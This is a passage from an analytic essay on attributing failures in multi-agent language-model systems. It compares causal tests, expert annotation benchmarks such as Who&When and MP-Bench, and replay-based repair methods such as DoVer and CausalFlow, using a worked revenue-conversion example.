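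Suppose each step in the revenue example could only be the correct action or the mistake that occurred. In the overdetermined run, the Researcher's 480 million then guarantees a wrong answer, since the result is 432 with the right rate and 384 with the wrong one. The set containing only that error is sufficient for failure and would not be without it, so the error is a cause. The same reasoning makes the Analyst's error a cause. In the joint case, the missing currency and the Analyst's assumption guarantee a failure only together, so each is necessary to the pair and both are causes. In the accumulation case, any four of the five faulty summaries guarantee a failure, but any three do not. Each of the five is therefore necessary to some sufficient set, so all five are causes.

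The failure to call the Checker is also a cause, if a missing action can count as an event. Omissions are harder to analyze when there are several. Suppose nobody calls the Checker, and the developer also forgot to give it permission to release answers. Correcting only one of these omissions would have changed nothing. According to the abstract of *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright considered such overdetermined omissions the most difficult cases of all and analyzed them in detail in the paper.

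### What "sufficient" has to mean

The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test looks formal but never defines the term, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) argues that a proper definition requires a causal model.

If the Analyst in the revenue example could have used any exchange rate, the Researcher's figure of 480 million dollars would no longer guarantee a wrong answer, because a rate of 0.9375 would convert it to the correct 450 million euros. The Analyst's rate of 0.80 would still guarantee a wrong answer, whether the Researcher reported 480 or 500 million. No sufficient set would then need the Researcher's error, so the test would no longer count it as a cause. Which sets are sufficient therefore depends on what the other agents might have done, which a trace does not record. Someone has to supply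 that information from knowledge of the system or by rerunning it.

Preemption is a harder case for the definition. The Analyst's rate of 0.80 seems sufficient for failure, since the user gets 400 if the Checker works properly and 350 if it doesn't. The Analyst's error would then count as a cause, even though the Analyst's number played no part in the actual failure. Wright, as Beckers explains it, avoids this by requiring causal sufficiency, which means that the failure must follow from the error through causal steps that actually took place, and not just logically. The 400 could reach the user only with the Checker's approval, which never happened. Every step from the Checker's 350 to the user did take place, so the Checker's error is the only cause.

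Not everyone accepts that this follows from the test. In a poisoning example, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* agrees that it matters whether the victim was still alive when the poison took effect, but questions how that fact helps under the most obvious definitions of "sufficient". Beckers uses causal models to make Wright's idea precise and adds the condition that the cause must make some difference compared with an alternative scenario. More directly, Du and Chen's system first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then tests the remaining ones and grades their responsibility. They prove that their test agrees with the NESS test in "monotone" models, a class that includes all their scenarios. Errors that cancel out, like 480 and 0.9375, are a reason to be careful about assuming that every agent system is monotone.

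The NESS test and minimal repair sets provide different information, and a developer may need both. The NESS test gives the same two causes, the Researcher and the Analyst, for joint causation and overdetermination. Only the repair sets show that one correction is enough in the joint case and that the overdetermined run needs two. In the preemption case, the repair set contains the Analyst and the Checker, as it would if their errors had overdetermined the answer, and only the NESS test shows that the Checker's error produced it.

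Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, separates the factual question of what contributed to a harm from the normative question of how far legal responsibility should extend. Wright also points out that "the cause" often refers only to the contributing factor that seems most significant for the purpose at hand. Failure labels are chosen in much the same way. The Who&When guideline allowed "some subjectivity" in choosing the responsible agent, and Liao and colleagues settle ties with preset principles. Such choices about what to emphasise can be sensible, but the benchmark scores them as if they were facts about the run.

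### Choosing the correction that helps most

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single label even when no single correction would save the run. If one correction would save it, the usual definition of the decisive error applies. If several errors contribute and no single correction is enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction produces "the largest reduction in the system failure".

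This rule is appealing when failure comes in degrees. If a program passes 40 of 100 tests, and correcting one step would raise that to 90 while correcting another would raise it to 50, a developer should start with the first. But DCFA defines a failure as an answer that differs from the right one, so a run either fails or succeeds. In the overdetermined revenue run, correcting either the Researcher or the Analyst alone still leaves a failure. Both reductions are therefore zero, and the rule cannot rank one correction above the other.

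DCFA therefore needs a finer measure, which it obtains in four stages:

1. A language model that has the right answer writes a corrected version of the whole trace.
2. For each step i, the method combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after i.
3. A language model predicts the final answer that this mixed trace would lead to.
4. The method converts the predicted answer and the right answer into numerical representations of their text and measures how similar they are. The gain for step i is the increase in similarity compared with correcting only the steps before i.

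The gain is thus the effect of correcting a step after all the earlier ones have been corrected, not the effect of correcting it alone. In the accumulation case, correcting any one summary alone reduces the error by the same amount, so the five are tied. Correcting them in order breaks the tie, but which summary has the largest gain depends on the measure. If the measure is pass or fail, only the second summary has a gain, because correcting it brings the answer within 5%. If the measure is distance from 450 million euros, the gains rise slowly from 6.4 million for the first summary to 6.8 million for the fifth, so the fifth has the largest gain, although the first was selected under the idealised reading.

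Text similarity is also a problem because it may not follow numerical distance. For example, "432 million euros" may not score as more similar to "450 million euros" than "400 million euros" does, even though it is numerically closer. The prediction stage does not reliably test one correction either, because the model is prompted to "fix any remaining dependent errors" and infer the correct final answer. This brings the method closer to the idealised reading, in which later mistakes disappear.

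DCFA starts from an initial guess and uses the gains to collect candidate events around it. A language model is then prompted to choose the candidate that was "causally decisive". The prompt does not mention the size of the gains, so the event with the largest gain does not necessarily receive the final label.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their rule with a real run from Who&When. The user asked which character was missing from a piece of code in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The WebSurfer agent found incomplete information at step 8, the Orchestrator carried on without checking it at step 9, and the Assistant invented the missing details at step 12. The team answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. Wang and colleagues present this as a failure with several contributing errors and select step 12 because correcting it helps most. Their appendix, however, describes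 step 12 as the only step whose correction could have prevented the error. If the appendix is right, step 12 is an ordinary decisive error and the example doesn't need the special rule. It is also unclear what a partial reduction would mean here, since one wrong character would be no more useful to the user than another.

DCFA matches the benchmark's labels better than the methods it was compared with. Averaged over six models, it found the exact labeled step in 44.8% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the strongest competitor. But every log in Who&When has one label, even if the failure had several causes. A method can score well by predicting which error the annotators would choose, and when several errors mattered, the score is little evidence of whether that choice was right.

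A more practical defence of the single label is that developers can use it repeatedly. On the idealised reading, they would correct the Researcher's year, see the run fail again with 400, get the label "Analyst, step 2", and correct the exchange rate. The accumulation and preemption cases would also take two rounds. Each round requires another run and another diagnosis, and agents may behave differently the next time, but the developer would eventually reach a working system. On the rerun reading, the process could not begin because there would be no first label. In the joint case, the process would stop too early on either reading, because the run succeeds once the Researcher states the currency, and the developer then has no reason to look at the Analyst's habit of assuming euros.

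## Why expert annotators disagree about the failing step

A benchmark with one label per run assumes that careful readers of the same log would choose the same step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026) argues that they would often disagree, and that several answers can be valid. Agents can reach the same goal by different routes, so whether a step counts as a mistake depends partly on the route the reader has in mind. In the paper's example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the team to search the web first, while the other accepts a team that starts by writing code.

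The decisive-error test replaces an action with a correct one, so annotators who disagree about the correct action are applying different tests. In the joint-causation version of the revenue example, the Researcher sends "500 million" without a currency and the Analyst assumes euros. One annotator may think that whoever reports a figure must state its unit, and another that whoever converts a figure must check its unit. Either correction would make the run succeed, and neither annotator has misread the log.

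### Three experts judge every step

To record such differences, In and colleagues built a benchmark called MP-Bench. Its 289 logs come from the same two sources as Who&When: 169 from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from teams assembled by CaptainAgent, averaging 8. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently judged whether each step in every log was faulty. For each step they judged faulty, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. Nobody told them which strategy to treat as correct.

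The benchmark then ranks the steps in each log by the share of experts who marked them, leaving out steps that nobody marked. In and colleagues recommend that developers start with the steps that all three experts marked.

All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps in the rankings, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

The MP-Bench percentages show that experts differ widely about what counts as a mistake, but not whether they agree about which mistake decided the outcome. The experts had to judge each action as correct or incorrect and mark every repetition of the same mistake, but they did not have to identify the decisive one. Suppose three experts mark the same serious error in a log, and each also marks two minor faults that the others let pass. Only one of the seven marked steps, or 14%, is then unanimous, although the experts agree completely about the serious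 error.

### Scoring a ranked list

Exact-step accuracy cannot score a ranking, so MP-Bench uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure common in research on search engines. Each step has a gain, which is higher if more experts marked it. The measure divides each gain by a discount that grows with the step's position in the model's list, then adds up the results:

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

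Here g₁ is the gain of the step the model ranks first, g₂ the gain of the one it ranks second, and so on. Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible ranking gives nDCG, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

In the overdetermined revenue run, the Researcher uses the wrong year and the Analyst uses the wrong exchange rate. Suppose three experts mark the Researcher's step, two mark the Analyst's, and one marks the Checker's approval. If each step's gain is the number of experts who marked it, the best ranking has a discounted sum of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76.

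| Model's list | Sum | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Analyst, Checker | 4.76 | 1.00 |
| Analyst, Researcher, Checker | 4.39 | 0.92 |
| Checker, Analyst, Researcher | 3.76 | 0.79 |
| Researcher only | 3.00 | 0.63 |

The third list reverses the experts' order but still scores 0.79 because it contains all the right steps. If the official label were "Researcher, step 1", the first choice in both the second and third lists would score zero on exact-step accuracy. An nDCG of 0.44 is therefore not comparable with an accuracy of 44%.

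The example uses linear gain. The usual exponential version replaces each gain g with 2^g − 1, which turns gains of 3, 2 and 1 into 7, 3 and 1. The second list's score then falls to 0.84 because the penalty for putting the unanimous step second is larger.

For each log, In and colleagues ran each model three times, asked it to list all the errors, and ranked the steps by how many runs included them. The table gives the nDCG for the top five steps in each ranking. All six models date from 2025.

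| Model | Magentic-One, exponential | Magentic-One, linear | CaptainAgent, exponential | CaptainAgent, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

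Most models score far above random, except o3-mini, which scores slightly below random on the CaptainAgent logs with linear gain. In and colleagues conclude from these results that models can attribute failures well when sampled several times, and that earlier benchmarks made them look weak by requiring one answer.

However, the repeated sampling seems to contribute little. At a temperature of zero, where a model's answers barely vary, GPT-5.1 had the same overall score as at a temperature of one (0.552), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 0.592 to 0.587. Only Qwen3-8B's score fell substantially. A single answer can already list several errors, so the scores may mostly reflect what a model finds in one reading. Combining three different models helped more, raising the best score on the Magentic-One logs from 0.44 to 0.50. In and colleagues attribute this gain to complementary viewpoints,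 but it could also come from the models cancelling out one another's mistakes.

### A second look at the Who&When labels

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reread existing labels before developing their method for repairing failed runs. They reviewed 29 Magentic-One logs from Who&When, all on GAIA tasks, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. They gave three reasons, some of which applied to the same log:

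- In nine logs, the team made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error.
- In five, the problem arose from coordination between agents, so blaming only one was questionable.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

One log shows the first two problems together. The task was to identify the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from a picture that NASA had published on its astronomy website in the first week of August 2015. The lead agent, called the Orchestrator, planned the work and gave instructions to WebSurfer. They made four attempts:

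1. Steps 0–38: WebSurfer scrolled through the picture archive. The official label is step 32, where it did not scroll straight to the bottom as instructed.
2. Steps 39–65: The team tried the website's calendar. Around step 53, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to select 2015 with a control that did not exist. WebSurfer did not report the problem and clicked on an unrelated control instead.
3. Steps 66–87: The team went back to an approach like the first. Near the end, it thought of working out the page's address from the pattern of other addresses.
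4. Steps 88–92: The team tried this idea until a content filter blocked a call to the language model.

If any of the four attempts had worked, the run would have succeeded, so their failures jointly caused the run to fail. The second attempt's failure may also have had joint causes. A valid instruction from the Orchestrator might have been enough, but so might a report from WebSurfer that the control was missing, since the Orchestrator could then have chosen another approach. The label records one error from the first attempt and omits the faulty exchange in the second. Annotators cannot establish from the log which of these corrections would have worked.

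Models matched uncertain labels much less often than certain ones. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 44% of the certain cases and 24% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-5 found it in 53% and 7%. Ma and colleagues infer that uncertain labels substantially lower the measured accuracy. One sentence in their appendix reverses the comparison, apparently by mistake, since the conclusion they draw from it fits these figures.

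That is plausible, but the certain cases may also have been easier. In five of the 15, the labelled step is where the content filter blocked the model, which is easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning. Half of the uncertain logs run past step 90, and accuracy tends to fall in long logs regardless of label quality. The groups are also very small.

The annotators did not treat the filter consistently. According to Ma and colleagues' notes, at least seven other logs hit the filter, but the annotators labeled an earlier step as the failure. In five of those seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at that earlier step. The annotators had to name an agent, even though a blocked call is not obviously any agent's mistake.

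### Earliest error or most serious error

The Who&When annotators chose the most severe mistake, but the benchmark's formula selects the earliest decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* acknowledges that severity can be subjective.

The benchmark's rules allow either the Researcher or the Analyst as the label for the overdetermined revenue run. The formula selects the Researcher on the idealised reading, but an annotator looking for the most serious mistake would probably choose the Analyst, whose error is larger.

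Under the written guideline, annotators first chose the agent with the most serious mistake, then labelled the first step at which that agent made any mistake. Following this rule literally could mean selecting a harmless slip. If the Analyst had misspelled a currency code, corrected it and only later used the wrong rate, annotators would have to label the misspelling as the failing step.

Each of the three annotators flagged between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and some disagreement remained when they voted on one another's uncertain cases. Ma and colleagues put the average initial disagreement at about 20%.

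These figures probably understate disagreement, because each log first went to only one expert. If that expert was confident but wrong, the only check was a later review by a colleague who could already see the proposed label, and people may be less likely to question an answer than to arrive at a different one themselves. The experts eventually reached consensus on every label, but we can't infer from this how often all three would have agreed if they had labelled each log independently.

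### Agreement in two other datasets

TraceElephant, the benchmark with naturally occurring failures, provides a more standard measure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports Krippendorff's alpha for the first round of labels, before the annotators discussed them. This statistic compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed far more often than chance would predict, but less about the step (0.64) than about the responsible agent (0.72). It is unclear how many logs these values cover, because alpha needs at least two labels for the same log and the paper describes the logs as evenly distributed among three annotators.

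TraceElephant's definition may have helped the annotators agree. They looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, a rule close to *CoEvo-RSI*'s. If the Checker has the annual report but never opens it, both rules select the Checker. Annotators who would otherwise disagree about whether the Researcher or the Checker caused the failure can therefore agree. Their agreement shows that they applied the same convention, even though correcting either agent's error could still have prevented the failure.

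TraceElephant's annotators also had more information. Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but leave out much of what they received, such as their full instructions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. In one of them, the researchers recovered the missing inputs by rerunning the original system, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Experts may therefore disagree even when a failure has only one cause, because the log lacks enough evidence to identify it.

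*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models as annotators to produce training labels for a method that finds the failing step from a model's internal activations. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs and named one step per run.

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
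| People reviewed the run | 384 | 26% |

The failed runs averaged 26 steps, so unanimity in half of them is far above chance. But the three judge models worked under the same protocol and may have agreed because of shared habits, such as preferring the first step that looks wrong. Where two models outvoted the third, the final label omits the third model's choice, which might have been another genuine cause.

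### Several causes, different plans or plain mistakes

Expert annotators can disagree for at least three reasons, and only the first implies that the failure had several causes. They may have found different errors that each contributed to the failure. They may agree about what happened but disagree about what a good plan required. Or one of them may have misread the log or overlooked something.

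Among the uncertain Who&When labels, those for logs with several attempts are good candidates for joint causation. Coordination problems can also have two causes, and annotators can disagree about whose job it was to prevent them. The seven labels with no clear error may be wrong, although Ma and colleagues allow that the original annotators could have interpreted those runs differently.

MP-Bench treats every expert's mark as a legitimate perspective, but a step that only one expert marked may be either a subtle error that the others missed or a mistake by the annotator. The experts' written reasons and proposed corrections could help distinguish these cases. If two experts propose different corrections and either would make the run succeed, their disagreement suggests that the failure has several causes. If an expert's reason contradicts the log, that suggests the expert made a mistake.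 However, MP-Bench uses a language model to merge the experts' texts into one explanation for each step. This makes the explanations easier to score, but it can blend the perspectives that the benchmark was designed to preserve.

A ranking also leaves out how the errors combine. In both the joint and the overdetermined revenue runs, all three experts could reasonably mark the Researcher and the Analyst, so the two rankings would be identical. As with the NESS test, a developer could not tell from the rankings whether to repair one step or both.

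Ordering the list by number of marks can also mislead. Three experts may mark an obvious but harmless mistake, while only one notices the early error that decided the outcome. A developer who followed the ranking would start with the mistake that is easiest to recognise, even if fixing another would help more.

### Did the single label cause the low scores?

Earlier work reported low accuracy, which In and colleagues attribute mainly to the assumption of one correct answer. Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of that assumption, because MP-Bench also used newer models, a more forgiving measure and a prompt that asked for every error. The prompt also described a log with numbered steps, whereas the original Who&When prompt left the model to count the steps itself.

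Ma and colleagues separately tested the effect of numbering. They kept the Who&When labels, the exact-step measure and GPT-4o, and changed only the All-at-Once prompt. They gave the model the correct answer to each task.

| Prompt | Exact step, Magentic-One logs | Exact step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 15% |
| With step numbers | 21% | 40% |
| With step numbers and annotator guidance | 24% | 35% |

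Without step numbers, the model's output identified a nonexistent step in 14% of the Magentic-One logs and 21% of the CaptainAgent logs. Numbering the steps eliminated this error and more than tripled accuracy on the long logs, even though the single labels stayed the same. The annotators' guidance raised accuracy on the long logs by the equivalent of fewer than two logs and lowered it on the short ones.

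Missing information also explains some of the difficulty. On TraceElephant, All-at-Once found the exact step in 16% of logs when given only the agents' outputs, and in 28% when also given their inputs and a description of the system. These results also rely on one label per run.

Even when the label is not in doubt, models can do badly depending on how they read the log. In *Who&When Pro*, the label is the error researchers inserted, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Jin and colleagues tested three 2026 models on its text logs. With All-at-Once, the models found the inserted error in 21% to 33% of cases, compared with 26% for random guessing. When the same models read the logs step by step, they found it in 60% to 64%.

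Ambiguous labels may still account for part of the low accuracy on Who&When. Reading step by step, the same three models found the labelled step in only 17% to 21% of the Magentic-One logs. But those logs are much longer, and inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

By a rough estimate from Ma and colleagues' review, a perfect method would still match 22 of the 29 labels (76%) if the seven with no clear error are all wrong. With the improved prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both reached only 24% on the full set of Magentic-One logs. GPT-5 missed nearly half of even the 15 labels that the reviewers considered certain.

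## Testing suspected causes by rerunning the system

When two annotators blame different steps, they could correct each step separately and rerun the system each time. Ma and colleagues built the debugging method DoVer ("do-then-verify") on this idea. They treat an attribution as a hypothesis that a successful repair supports and a failed repair may refute. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls for similar evidence for any claim that something in an agent's history made it fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader of a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure.

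Diagnosing a failure by reading its trace is also unreliable in practice. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, inserted single faults into successful runs of a coding agent and had a language model diagnose 1,354 of the resulting failures. The model's first guess at the type of fault was right in 62.0% of cases, but it found the exact step in only 36.9%. They also prove that if a trace fits two possible causes, rereading it cannot bring the rate of wrong repairs below a fixed minimum. Running a test whose result depends on the cause can bring the rate below that minimum.

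### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

DoVer needs a system that saves its full state at every step. The published Who&When logs lack this information, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again with GPT-4o and collected new failures. DoVer then works in four stages:

1. It splits the run into attempts. A language model marks the steps where the team makes or revises its plan, and each attempt lasts from one such step to the next.
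2. It proposes a fault in each attempt, consisting of an agent, a step and a reason.
3. It writes an edit, which changes either the lead agent's plan or one of its instructions to another agent. The model that writes the edit can see the correct answer, but its prompt forbids it to reveal the answer.
4. It replays the attempt. DoVer restores the state just before the chosen step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times per edit because agents may behave differently each time.

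In the new run of the task about NASA's picture archive, WebSurfer again scrolled aimlessly. In its edit, DoVer instructed WebSurfer to search the right week for phrases such as "city lights", and the team then named the correct architects.

Each edit receives one of four verdicts:

- Validated: at least two of the three reruns succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and make clear progress, by more than 20% of the task's milestones.
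- Refuted: the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns, but without that much progress.
- Inconclusive: all other cases, typically because the agents did not carry out the edit.

A language model extracts up to five milestones from a human solution, then judges how many the agents reached and whether they followed the edit.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
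|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, further Level 1 tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

GSMPlus consists of maths problems, which a different team of agents solved. It has no human solutions to take milestones from, so it has no verdicts.

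The percentages are calculated over attempts, and one failed run can contain several. For the GAIA tasks from Who&When, DoVer edited 99 attempts in 25 failed runs and validated 16 of the edits. Those 16 could come from 16 different runs, or from a few runs that each had several working repairs. Ma and colleagues write that many failures have more than one viable repair, but they do not count those failures. The experiment therefore confirms that alternative repairs exist, but it does not show how often a single label would omit one.

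Many verdicts are inconclusive because DoVer edits only what the lead agent writes, and these edits cannot give another agent a new ability. In one run, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer's edits could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive. The missing tool had contributed to those failures, but a label naming a step would have identified one of WebSurfer's actions instead.

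A "refuted" verdict can also be misleading. In the overdetermined revenue run, an edit that corrects only the Researcher's year would still produce a wrong answer. DoVer would label the diagnosis refuted, or at best partially validated, although the Researcher did make a mistake. DoVer tests each edit in its own rerun and never combines two, so it cannot check whether correcting this mistake together with another would fix the run. The verdict was fair in a different run, where DoVer's diagnosis was wrong that WebSurfer had failed to open a file. WebSurfer opened the file as the edit instructed, and the run failed as before.

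### Changing every step in turn

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, leave out the initial diagnosis and try to correct every step before the final answer. Their method works on the traces of a single agent. For each step sᵢ, a language model writes three corrected versions, and the method checks what final answer each would lead to. The step's causal responsibility score is

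CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the corrections turns the failure into a success; otherwise CRS(sᵢ) = 0.

CausalFlow's test is close to the decisive-error test, but it keeps every step that scores 1 instead of only the earliest. Changing one step repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

| Benchmark | Failures | Repaired | How the outcome was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Model's prediction |
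| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Rerun against tests |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Model's prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Model's prediction |

Only the 201 MBPP repairs were tested by rerunning the system. For the other 354, a language model predicted how the run would have continued. (According to one sentence in the appendix, GSM8K was rerun too, but three other passages describe prediction.) In a manual audit of 60 repairs from the two web benchmarks, most of those clear enough to score were correct. However, the audit tested the model's grading, and only a rerun could show what the agent would have done.

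The MBPP repairs have a different limitation, because a step in those traces can be an entire program and one correction can remove several bugs. If a program with two bugs fails and the model rewrites it correctly, CausalFlow records one responsible step, whereas a trace that listed each function separately might need two corrections. Whether correcting one step can repair a failure therefore depends partly on how the log divides the work into steps.

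Bonagiri and colleagues report that in most repaired traces only one or two steps scored 1, and conclude that many failures are localised. Their follow-up test suggests that failures on GSM8K are less localised. With five corrections per step, 96 traces had at least one repair. These traces contained 615 steps where two or more corrections worked, an average of more than six per trace, compared with about one or two on the other benchmarks. In a chain of sums, one early mistake leaves a wrong number in every later step, and replacing that number at any of them may restore the answer.

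The model that writes the corrections is given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer made almost no difference on GSM8K, but on SealQA Hard it cut the share of corrections that worked from 62.6% to 41.4%. A developer who doesn't know the answer should therefore expect fewer corrections to work on tasks like those in SealQA Hard.

### What it means when several repairs work

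If several repairs work, the run may have had several decisive errors, but a working repair does not prove that the repaired step contained a mistake. In the original revenue example, giving the Analyst the correct dollar figure would also have made the run succeed, although only the Researcher was at fault. Replay finds the steps where a repair works, but someone still has to judge whether the agent acted badly there, given what it knew.

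*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scored models by whether their repairs worked. It gave 13 models the same 62 failed runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, and asked each model to replace one action. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns. Two others replaced the action at step 34 with an order lookup, and the agent then succeeded in three of five. Scoring against a single labeled error step would have marked one group wrong, even though both had found a useful correction.

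Canale and Soulis accept that this measure does not identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either action may lead to the right refund. An operator trying to rescue the run could choose the later step because it leaves less for the agent to get wrong afterwards, but a developer trying to prevent future failures would probably learn more from the earlier one.

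### Randomness between reruns

The decisive-error definition assumes that a corrected run has one outcome. Agents built on language models are partly random, so the same correction can succeed in one run and fail in the next. When Bonagiri and colleagues repeated their method three times on the same 12 maths failures, it repaired seven, eight and six of them.

An unedited rerun can also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore subtract that chance. For a new action a′ at step t, their score is

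ρ(t, a′) = (share of reruns that succeed with a′) − (share that succeed with the original action),

with five reruns for each share. In the compensation run, one model changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed. Repeating the original refund succeeded in three of five, so the edit scored −60 percentage points. The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points over the 62 failures, although none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant.

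DoVer has no such control, which makes its success rates hard to interpret. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability p, a useless edit would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three rule with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Estimates of p vary widely. Canale and Soulis cite a study of multi-agent failures in which 6.90% of unguided reruns succeeded. In their own experiment, restarting from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. If every run had the lower chance of success, 1.4% of useless edits would pass, compared with 19% at the higher chance. DoVer validated about 16% of its edits on the Who&When tasks, so luck could explain anywhere from almost none to all of those validations.

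Other evidence from Ma and colleagues favours the lower estimate. They tested two methods of criticising the final answer and then trying to improve it, one of which gave the agents an extra round of work. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, although restarting from the middle of a run might give the agents a better chance than revising at the end.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for randomness in its definition of a cause. The method resamples a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah validated it on synthetic examples with known causes.

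Restoring the environment exactly is a separate problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, to rule out variation from a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, the copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they diverged in 20 states. The saved states had left out the random number generator's current position. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched.

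The copies had agreed with one another, so comparing restored runs only with each other would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of replay accuracy in the methods they examined, including DoVer. The practical effect is still unknown because the final score was the same in all their tests. Canale and Soulis avoid the issue by using a deterministic environment and checking that every recorded result recurs exactly before they make a change.

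### When no single edit works

If none of the edits tried prevents the failure on its own, the failure may be overdetermined, the task may be beyond the agents' abilities, or the search may have missed a repair that exists. Combining edits tests the first explanation, giving the agents a better tool or model tests the second, and trying more corrections tests the third.

Bonagiri and colleagues found that repair rates rose until they tried three corrections per step and improved little after that. Canale and Soulis tried 13 diagnosing models on 62 cases, and in five cases none of the models found an action that led to even one success. They suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, but they did not test pairs of corrections.

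In the VERSE experiments, Wang and colleagues had a language model propose corrections to 298 failed runs of a coding agent. They counted a repair only if it also worked in a second replay. One edit repaired 50.3% of the failures. Allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%, with an average of 1.65 edits. About 50 runs, a quarter of all those repaired, were therefore repaired only when the model could make more than one edit.

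Those 50 runs are good candidates for overdetermined failures. The agent is unlikely to have lacked the ability, because it had solved each of these tasks in another run. But some runs may have been fixable by correcting a single step that the model missed at first. Others may have succeeded by luck, which a second replay makes less likely but does not rule out. To show that a failure needed two corrections, the researchers would have to remove each one in turn and check that the run failed again.

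### Searching for minimal repair sets

The most direct way to find repairs that need two corrections is to try every pair of steps. A trace with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The Magentic-One logs in MP-Bench average 33 steps, and a log of that length has 528 pairs. Testing each pair three times takes 1,584 runs, assuming there is only one possible correction for each step. With three possible corrections for each step, every pair has nine combinations, and testing them all takes 14,256 runs.

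Delta debugging, a method from software engineering, takes less computation. It shrinks a long input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes its main algorithm, ddmin, which splits the input in two and tests each part. If either part still causes the crash, the search continues with that part alone. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the input into smaller parts and tests each one, as well as the input without that part. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the crash disappear.

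To search for repairs, a developer could start with a set of corrections that together make the run succeed, then use the same procedure to remove the unnecessary ones. Suppose the developer of the overdetermined revenue system corrects the year, the exchange rate, the format of the source reference and the wording of the approval. With all four corrections, the system gives the right answer.

1. The year and the reference format alone give 400 million euros, which is wrong. The exchange rate and the wording alone give 432 million, also wrong.
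2. None of the four corrections works alone. Leaving out the reference format still gives 450 million, so the developer drops it.
3. Leaving out the wording also gives 450 million, so the developer drops that too.
4. Removing either the year or the exchange rate now brings back the failure. These two corrections form a minimal repair set.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that the result of ddmin need not be the smallest possible. The algorithm checks only that no single correction can be removed. Removing two at once might still work, unless the system is monotone, which here means that an extra correction never undoes a success. Errors that cancel out, like the 480 million dollars and the rate of 0.9375, violate this condition because correcting only one of them makes the answer wrong.

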